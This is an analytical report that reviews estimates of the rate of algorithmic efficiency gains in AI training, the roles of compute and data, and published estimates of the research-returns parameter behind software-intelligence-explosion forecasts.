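| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training, measured by many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (three families) | 1.77 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.30 |
| Scher | Training, catching up, best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 3.00 |

Every interval in the table contains the range from twofold to sixfold. This is some evidence that progress has been fast, but the estimates are not independent, because several rely on Epoch AI's data on training computation and benchmark results. An error in that data would affect all of those estimates.

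Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold and a tenfold annual gain to a thousandfold. Post-training could account for most of the difference between the two rates. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training, without explaining how it arrived at it. Combined with a threefold annual gain in pre-training, that would make ninefold a year.

The other evidence on post-training mostly concerns single improvements. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks, and that various earlier techniques brought gains of between fivefold and 30-fold each. These numbers are not yearly rates, because a tenfold improvement that happens once adds 2.3 log points in the year it arrives and nothing after that.

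Missing data make the problem worse for recent models. Companies often do not disclose how much computation they use for training, and they publish very little about post-training. This gap began to matter much more in late 2024, because every model that Ho, Denain and colleagues found to have advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If post-training grew in one year from almost nothing to half of all training computation, but the available figures covered only pre-training, the true total would be twice the recorded amount. A real threefold gain would then look like a sixfold gain.

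Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if developers prepare models for the tests in ways that help little with other tasks. Anson Ho thinks this should reduce the estimates only slightly, since models also improve on other tasks.

A simple comparison supports the lower half of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from the scores of GPT models that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year over that period. The estimate depends on a single benchmark, so it cannot rule out faster progress in areas such as mathematics and programming, where reasoning models have improved the most.

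*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents experimental evidence on how much of the measured gain would have appeared without larger training runs and better data.

### Whether the rate has changed

Most of these studies estimate one average rate for the whole period, and only a few test whether it changed. Ho and colleagues allowed for different rates before and after a cutoff, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Their central estimate of the rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They estimate that the transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 (interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but they could easily have missed a smaller change in either direction.

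Ho and colleagues also found that algorithms contributed a falling share of total improvement. Better methods accounted for about 41% of the progress between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 19% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3. Computing budgets grew much faster in the later period, which would lower the share due to methods even if methods kept improving at the same pace. They favour this explanation over diminishing returns because they found no slowdown in their before-and-after test.

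Later data suggest that progress has sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of frontier models over time, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. The break came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a factor of 1.95. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four.

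The statistical evidence for the break is not strong. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one in 38% of cases on average. The observed ratio also fell just short of 2, the threshold they had set for counting a change as an acceleration. The time horizons provide some support, but they cover many of the same models.

Both series measure capability, which also depends on training computation, so we have to subtract the contribution of computation to estimate the change in algorithmic efficiency. If training computation grew fourfold a year throughout and s is 0.168 as before, computation contributed 0.233 units a year. This leaves 0.119 units a year for better methods before the break and 0.456 after it, so efficiency gains rose from about twofold a year to about 15-fold. If algorithmic progress had not changed, training computation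 would have had to grow 30-fold a year after the break to explain the acceleration.

On these assumptions, algorithmic progress has sped up far more than capability itself. But the calculation is fragile, because it applies a value of s estimated from a few LLaMA models to reasoning models, which also use much more computation to answer questions. The capability score is not adjusted for this, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency may come from using more computation on each answer. Anson Ho also thinks that progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training, but is unsure what the earlier rate was.

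Efficiency data alone cannot determine the exponent β, even if the measured rate of improvement is precise and constant. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that A rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, although they never observed a gain that large directly. With constant research effort and the β of 0.476 estimated for Stockfish, that rise would have reduced the relative growth rate of A more than a hundredfold. No such slowdown is visible, but growing research effort could have hidden it. A jump in effort could also have caused the apparent acceleration in 2024.

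## How much of the measured gain depends on larger compute and better data

The efficiency data have another problem besides growing research effort. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain, but their formula attributes to the passage of time any gain that the number of parameters and tokens can't explain. That could include the effects of much larger training runs and better training text over the same years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT retrained old and new designs under the same conditions to find out where the gain came from.

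### Retraining the old designs

The researchers ran ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time, on a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced each component with an older alternative and compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
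| The AdamW optimiser in place of a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they don't multiply. The individual results predicted that reversing four components at once would cause a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. This may be because an old component works worse in a new design than it did in the old one.

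The team also found that the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Published estimates suggest further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

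### A gain that grows with the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the remainder. It fell as computation to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer. The difference looks minor, but it has a large effect:

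- With 1,000 times as much computation, the transformer's loss above the floor falls by a factor of 1000^0.093, or 1.90.
- For the same improvement, the LSTM needs 1.90^(1/0.067), or roughly 14,500, times as much computation.

The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM is therefore more than fourteen times as large in the bigger run, although neither design has changed. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about five years. Anyone who kept using the LSTM as the baseline would see steady algorithmic progress over that period.

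An early transformer had an exponent of −0.089, close to that of a modern transformer, so most changes since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The team extrapolated all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget they assign to 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale | Grows with computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
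| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% | Assumed not to |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

The rebalancing corrects an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computation into larger models. Two years later, the study that introduced Chinchilla found that developers should increase model size and data about equally. With the constants that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues use, a budget of 10^22 FLOP gives a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens under the older rule, and about 5 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens under the newer one. The two rules differ more at larger budgets, so the correction saves more in larger runs. It is unclear how many developers followed the older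 rule.

The 3,360-fold total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain. Better data, better tokenisation and many small improvements might explain the rest, but so might an error in the extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with transformers.

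The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more secure than the estimate of the total, because it holds under all these variations of the exponent. The estimated share from scale-dependent changes may even be too low. The MIT team assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold advantage, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two studies in which this advantage also grows with computation. One study puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

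### Why A is no longer a single stock

The power-law equation treats A as a stock that research adds to. If the benefit of a method also depends on training computation, T, the measured growth of A has two parts:

measured growth of A = growth from research + e × growth of T

Here e is the elasticity of the compute-equivalent gain with respect to training computation, T. On fixed hardware T doesn't grow, so only the first part of the growth in A remains. Past growth in A therefore overstates what research alone would have achieved.

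The size of the second part depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design that use more computation each year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, or 0.49 log points, which is half of Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Compared with ordinary transformers, it doesn't grow, because the advantage stays at 2-fold.

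Tillman uses an earlier version of the MIT results, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, to estimate the gain without growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, and A would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of this 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so the estimate would be far lower for a period without a comparable invention.

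Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stayed constant, which would also halve the returns parameter r. If λ is 0.5 and r falls from 1 to 0.5, β rises from 0.5 to 1 and the fixed-effort exponent falls from 0.5 to 0. Forethought accepts that this could prevent a software intelligence explosion, but classifies the problem as a shortage of computation rather than data.

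Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix. The usual model measures capability, C, by effective compute, so that C = A·T. They replace it with

C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100 in some suitable unit. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 achieves nothing. If T then also rises to 1,000, C jumps to 1,000,000. Someone who assumes the usual model and calculates A as C/T will conclude that algorithms improved tenfold during that jump, when in fact only computation grew.

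In this model, once A is above T, 1% more A adds nothing to capability, while 1% more T adds 2%. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their elasticity of 6.5 with data on training compute and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, assuming that both have the same effect. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when algorithmic gains depend on scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop producing better AI researchers until more hardware arrives, no matter how productive the research is.

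Actual progress has depended less on scale than this. At 10^16 FLOP, the MIT team's results still suggest a gain of up to 20-fold, though this is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### Whether researchers could have found something else

These gains may reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues raise the objection to their own model that developers expected computation to keep growing, and so had good reason to seek methods suited to large training runs. If computation were limited for the long term, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

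Anson Ho of Epoch AI is more doubtful. He thinks large gains at constant computation are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. A partial answer is that researchers have had little incentive to look. The NanoGPT speedrun gave them one, and training became about 35 times as fast in two years, partly thanks to techniques borrowed from elsewhere. That doesn't show that a similar effort would work for language models in general, but it makes past progress at small scales a poor upper limit on what a determined search could find.

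Tillman adds that growing computation makes good methods easier to recognise. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in a large enough run, but a small run might not show the difference. Researchers on fixed hardware would lack this advantage. But if hardware growth stopped only after training runs had become much larger than today's, many methods that work only at that scale might still be undiscovered. Scale dependence therefore lowers the estimate of past progress at constant computation and makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress.

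### Millidge's case for data

Training data are the other part of the remainder. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that a large fraction of the progress forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from training data that better match the tasks people want models to do. His main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice questions.

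According to Millidge, Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from training models on material that resembles the tests. That can be a real improvement if the tests represent useful work, but it is little evidence that models have become better at learning.

Millidge admits that his case rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training older and newer designs on older and newer data with the same amount of computation, to see which change matters more.

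Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better training recipes gave 3.7.

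The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. These two gains would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent, so they must overlap, as the individual gains did in the MIT ablations. Crediting data with its full 12-fold gain leaves only 1.25-fold for model recipes, while crediting the recipes first leaves about 4-fold for data. In logarithmic terms, data's share is therefore roughly between half and nine-tenths, and even the lower figure supports Millidge at this scale.

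The result depends on the choice of tests and datasets. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and program code, scored lower than models trained on the older web text that Patel and Han used as their 2019 dataset. Their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which may capture little of the benefit of that variety. Programming tests would probably have favoured other data. The experiment also underestimates new designs that mainly help by making very large training runs possible, because it included no such runs.

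### Which data gains can continue

Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were made by filtering poor text out of the same archive of web pages. Gains from filtering are limited because there is only so much good text to select. Cunningham and colleagues also think better filtering is probably a one-time boost.

Filtering may also help less as models grow. A large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much because it has more capacity to spare than a small one. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large training run has to repeat it many times, which lowers performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study Tillman cites, found that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. If this holds for the largest models, the 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP overstates how much filtering helps them. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grows with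 scale.

Post-training data are easier to expand. Companies pay experts to write worked solutions and build reinforcement learning environments, such as copies of websites where a model practises tasks. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training and more computation for reinforcement learning. This shows that models can improve substantially without new pre-training, but not how much of the improvement came from better data and how much from extra computation.

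Developers can repeat these gains for one skill after another as long as they keep paying for new data, and that spending is part of research effort, R. If it has grown faster than the rest of R, an estimate of r that includes the resulting gains in A but leaves out the spending will be too high. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on data grows three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on computation, but he doesn't have the figures to show this.

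AI could also do some of the work of improving data. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past data improvements were the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help design better environments for reinforcement learning.

Improving data becomes harder once models surpass the experts who supply their examples. Forethought argues that data quality has so far risen towards a ceiling set by what skilled people know or have built. Above that ceiling, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and training the next model on the result. Forethought thinks this is possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but expects data quality to improve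 more slowly this way.

Forethought concludes that progress could still accelerate, because the slowdown would be about the same at every later stage. In the power-law equation, if every step takes 50% longer, the constant k falls by a third and the exponent stays the same. But if good examples get harder to create as models move further beyond human ability, the exponent falls too. Forethought notes that data quality has already approached the ceiling in many areas, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. These areas are a weak test, though, because companies have been paying for more expert work at the same time.

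## Published estimates of r for AI research

Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to a detailed record for Stockfish, but nobody has a record that detailed for AI research as a whole. Most estimates of r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, instead come from dividing the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of effort. The first rate is disputed and the second is uncertain, so r is uncertain too.

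### How fast research effort has grown

Headcount is the simplest measure of effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers that its workforce has grown about 2.3-fold a year, or 0.85 log points, since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tadepalli cites a similar rate for AI laboratories in general, 2.4-fold a year, and uses 0.86 log points as his central value. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points.

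Researchers also need computation for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's yearly spending that this input grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7-fold. To combine the two inputs, they use a weighted sum:

growth of effort = w × growth of experiment compute + (1 − w) × growth of staff

The weight w is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more experiment compute. Nobody has measured it directly, so Ho and Whitfill infer it from how OpenAI divides its budget. Suppose a company spends $2 on compute for every $1 on researchers, so that 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff. If the company has divided its budget well, the extra compute must also add twice as much research effort. Otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by shifting spending to whichever input added more per dollar. If doubling both inputs also doubles effort,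 the weights are two thirds for compute and one third for researchers, the same as their shares of spending.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computation and $700 million on salaries, so computation made up 59% of the total. When Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, include stock pay and use a broader definition of research spending, the share is about 75%. They take the average, 0.67, so effort grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 log points a year. The exact share hardly matters, since 59% would give 1.12 and 75% would give 1.19.

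The assumption that OpenAI could buy as much computation as it wanted matters more. If chips were scarce and the company wanted more than it could buy, computation should get a larger weight than its share of the budget, which would lower r. The 3.7-fold growth is also in spending, so it understates the growth in computation if prices fell. Tadepalli cites an improvement in hardware performance per dollar of about 1.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's costs fell at that rate, its experiment compute grew by 1.56 log points a year and its total effort by 1.33, which would also lower r.

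### How r depends on the choice of figures

The table combines four estimates of efficiency growth with two estimates of effort growth. Tadepalli derives the lowest efficiency estimate, 0.09, from the MIT team's retraining experiments by counting only the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that did not depend on the scale of training.

| Efficiency growth, in log points a year | What it covers | r if effort is staff only (0.86) | r if effort is staff and computation (1.15) |
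|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Gains that do not depend on scale | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | Pre-training, Ho and colleagues | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 1.27 | Training, Whitfill and colleagues' time horizons | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| 2.30 | All training, Anson Ho's best guess | 2.68 | 2.00 |

With Ho and colleagues' estimate, r is above 1 if we count only staff and below 1 if we also count computation. Those two cells of the table differ only in how they measure research input. r is above 1 only if efficiency grows more than 2.4-fold a year under the staff measure, or more than 3.2-fold under the combined measure. The central estimates for image classifiers (2.5-fold) and for pre-training language models (2.7-fold) fall between these thresholds.

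The 0.09 figure is probably too low even for research on fixed hardware, because it excludes the transformer's whole advantage as an effect of scale. The MIT results suggest a gain of up to 20-fold even at a constant 10^16 FLOP. Spread over the same eleven years, a 20-fold gain is 0.27 log points a year, which gives an r of 0.32 or 0.24. So r is far below 1 under either measure of effort if we exclude the gains that came from larger training runs.

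### Building on an estimate for image recognition

Several published values of r start from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. That estimate is the main evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who give it an interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson compare this with algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. They measure effort by the number of US programming jobs, which rose about 12-fold from 1970 to 2014, and the number of computer science degrees, which rose 20- to 25-fold. These are increases of around 7% a year, so r is about 4, or 3.6 if we calculate it in log points. Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat this figure with great caution. Most programmers do no research on algorithms, so the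 estimate is useful only if research grew about as fast as programming in general.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate for two reasons. Better post-training and faster-running models add to the gains from better training, which might double r. New capabilities might double it again, because a more capable system does more research than a copy of an old one that runs on less compute. Applying both adjustments in full to the vision estimate would give 5.6. They settle on a range of 1 to 4, which is a judgement rather than a calculated result. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale, to allow for hardware that no longer grows.

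Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes similar adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
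| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden double r to account for capability, because the starting value counts doublings of training efficiency and they want doublings of the research that AI systems can do. To choose this factor, they ask how many times a workforce of AI researchers would have to double to match the benefit of training a model with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. With 1.7, the final value of r would be 1.0, and with 2.5 it would be 1.5.

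The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the nine-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for a fixed target. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to hardware growth, which let researchers develop methods for untried scales. They may be right, and the reduction is close to the halving that Forethought later suggested for progress at constant training computation. But the interval around the nine-month figure is wide, so the difference could also be chance.

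For the last step, Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before reaching its limit, and they assume that r falls evenly to zero as it does. They expect about three of those ten orders of magnitude by 2030, which would lower r by about 30%.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, obtained by dividing and multiplying its central value of 1.2 by three. It treats r as uniformly distributed over this range on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1, which gives the paper's probability of roughly 60% for accelerating progress. The paper states that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence its results, and one reader on the forum LessWrong worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The step-by-step calculation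 is still useful because it shows where an estimate above 1 comes from. Leaving out only the increase for post-training lowers the result to about 0.8.

### Counting papers, counting staff

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of r with Erdil and colleagues' Bayesian method. They measured effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. For language models, they counted papers listed under both natural language processing and deep learning. This gave an r of 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The equivalent count for computer vision gave 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09.

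The language-model interval lies entirely above 1, but it assumes that papers are a good measure of effort, which Ho and Whitfill doubt. Their other measure is OpenAI's staff and computation. Dividing their 1.1 log points of efficiency growth by the 1.15 for this measure gives an r of 0.96, which is below the interval. Both calculations use nearly the same efficiency growth, so the difference comes from effort, which must have grown about half as fast when measured by papers.

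Publication counts could easily miss a growing share of the work. If AI companies have become more secretive about their methods, the number of papers has grown more slowly than the amount of research, and the estimate of 1.89 is too high. Ho and Whitfill also point out that the count leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer to its output, were largely inspired by work on computer vision. But including all vision papers would add a lot of research that never helped language models.

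Tadepalli measures effort by staff but uses a different measure of efficiency. He wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of hardware can run, so he gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of falling costs for running models. Because that estimate covers only a small set of open models over a short period, he adds three training-based estimates, each with a weight of one sixth.

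| Source | Growth in log points a year | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.585 |
| Pre-training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.165 |
| Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.153 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.015 |
| Pooled rate | | | 0.92 |

Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. The weights are a matter of judgement, and they determine whether r is above or below 1. Equal weights would give a pooled rate of 0.79 and an r of 0.92. If we drop the scale-independent estimate and split its weight between the other two training estimates, r rises to 1.24.

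Tadepalli also simulates the uncertainty by drawing both growth rates at random many times. The 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1 in 56% of the draws. The interval understates the disagreement among his sources because he sets the spread of the pooled rate by averaging the uncertainty within each source, leaving out the differences between sources. His 95% range for efficiency growth is therefore 0.42 to 2.02, which excludes 0.09, even though that is one of his four inputs.

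| Estimate | Improvement measured | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, including capability | Mostly numbers of researchers | none | 1 to 4 (0.5 to 2 on constant hardware) |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, including capability | Researchers, with computation held constant | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
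| Ho and Whitfill | Training image classifiers | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill's company data | Training language models | OpenAI's staff and computation | 0.96 | none |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The central values are fairly close together, but they aren't independent. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision data, Ho and Whitfill use vision data for one of their estimates, and Tadepalli includes vision in his pooled estimate. Tadepalli also takes his figure for staff growth partly from Ho and Whitfill.

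The values also don't all measure the same thing. Davidson and Houlden count only the contribution of researchers. Their central assumptions are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a weight of one half for researchers, which give r = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. Under the same assumptions, r as defined here (λ/β) is 2.4. Their figure allows for constant experiment compute, while Tadepalli's 1.07 does not, so the two values are close mostly by coincidence.

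### Which way the errors point

Tadepalli notes that his growth rates come from different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the data on running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012. Effort probably grew more slowly before ChatGPT attracted so much investment. If so, dividing efficiency growth from earlier years by recent staff growth would make r too low. If effort grew by 0.5 log points a year over the period covered by Ho and colleagues' efficiency growth rate of 0.99, r would be about 2.0 instead of 1.15.

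Headcount may cause an error in the same direction. OpenAI's staff numbers include sales and product support staff, whose numbers may have grown faster than those of researchers. Tadepalli mentions a growth rate of 110% a year (0.74 log points) for software researchers, although it comes from calibrating a model, not from a count. That rate would raise his r from 1.07 to 1.24. OpenAI may also have grown unusually fast. Ho and Whitfill say that AI companies in general have almost doubled their staff each year, which would put r at 1.33 or more.

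Changes in the quality of researchers could bias estimates of r in either direction. If a company hires its most talented people first, its headcount grows faster than its research effort and the estimate is too low. If researchers become more productive through experience and better tools, including AI, effort grows faster than headcount and the estimate is too high. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research effort over the period he studies, but this becomes less plausible as developers use AI for more of their work. All these measures of effort also leave out spending on training data, which could make the estimates too high as well.

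Estimates of r also depend on whether they count research outside the leading companies. OpenAI often builds on academic work, and Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computation have probably both grown more slowly in universities. Including universities would then lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. With the sector-wide growth rate of 0.21 log points, Tadepalli's pooled efficiency rate would give an r of 4.4. That is an extreme case, since it gives an engineer at a small company as much weight as a researcher at OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill also say that outside ideas may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

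We can also work out the error if efficiency isn't growing at the steady rate that the ratio method assumes. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, itself changes at the rate λ·g_R − β·g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. If we call this rate of change h and solve for r, we get

r = g_A/g_R + h/(β·g_R)

The simple ratio is correct when h is zero, too low when progress is speeding up, and too high when progress is slowing down. With Tadepalli's growth rates and the β of 0.476 from Stockfish, it gives an r of 1.07. If efficiency growth is on course to double in two years, h is 0.35 and r is 1.9. If it is on course to halve in two years, r is 0.2.

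The apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 therefore suggests that the ratio is too low. But the correction is valid only if growing effort caused the acceleration. If an unusually lucky discovery caused it, such as how to train reasoning models, the formula overstates the return to effort. In that case, growth may soon slow again, and even the uncorrected ratio could be too high.

### The case for experiments

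These errors go in both directions and nobody knows how large they are, so more estimates of the same kind would not help much. Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose three kinds:

- To find out how much progress depends on data, researchers could vary training data and algorithms separately.
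- To find out how much progress depends on computation, they could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the algorithms.
- To find out whether cheap experiments are enough, they could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Assigning research budgets by lottery would provide the instrumental variable that Erdil and colleagues could not find, because a lottery changes budgets without regard to how promising the research is. The MIT team's retraining experiments and Patel and Han's comparison of recipes and datasets are small-scale versions of the other two proposals.

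Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle everything. Testing a method at the largest scale takes as much computation as training a leading model, so few organisations could do it. Jones's equation might also be the wrong model. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, although even the best would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested an alternative in which the current quality of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment. Ho and Whitfill consider this more realistic but harder to estimate.

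*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, argues for more pessimism about near-term experiments. AI systems will probably not be able to do all the work of AI research for the next year or two, so their progress will stall, as in Cunningham and Shetty's model. An experiment would then show diminishing returns even if a later system that could do all the work would not face them. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from tests of AI agents, such as METR's. It is a weaker objection to Ho and Whitfill's proposals, because people can do the research in the budget experiment, and the comparisons of data and scale do not depend on who invented the methods.

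However, none of the three experiments would directly measure β, one of the two quantities that determine r. To measure it, a team would need to keep its resources constant while efficiency doubled several times. If β matched the Stockfish estimate, growth would slow by 28% after one doubling, which would be easy to miss when progress is irregular, and by 73% after four. Four doublings would take almost three years even if progress stayed at the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field.

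Better records could help sooner. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Eth and Davidson propose that AI companies continuously measure their software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders. A company that also recorded its research staff and experiment compute over the same years could avoid comparing inputs and efficiency gains from different periods, and would not need to rely on total headcount or published papers.

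## What happens to the exponent when AI does the research

The formula for full automation, p = 1 − β + λ, assumes that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. This would be true if AI did all the research and doubling A only doubled the number of AI researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because it adds researchers without making them better. In practice, people still do much of the research, so effort may rise less than proportionally with A. But better methods also make AI more capable, which may make effort rise more than proportionally.

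Cunningham and colleagues split this response into two links. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises AI capability by ψ%, and that a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by φ%. Effort then rises by φψ%, which raises the rate of improvement by λφψ%. Adding the direct effect of A gives the total exponent:

p = 1 − β + λφψ

This is above 1 when λφψ is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition for acceleration as a product:

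r × φ × ψ > 1

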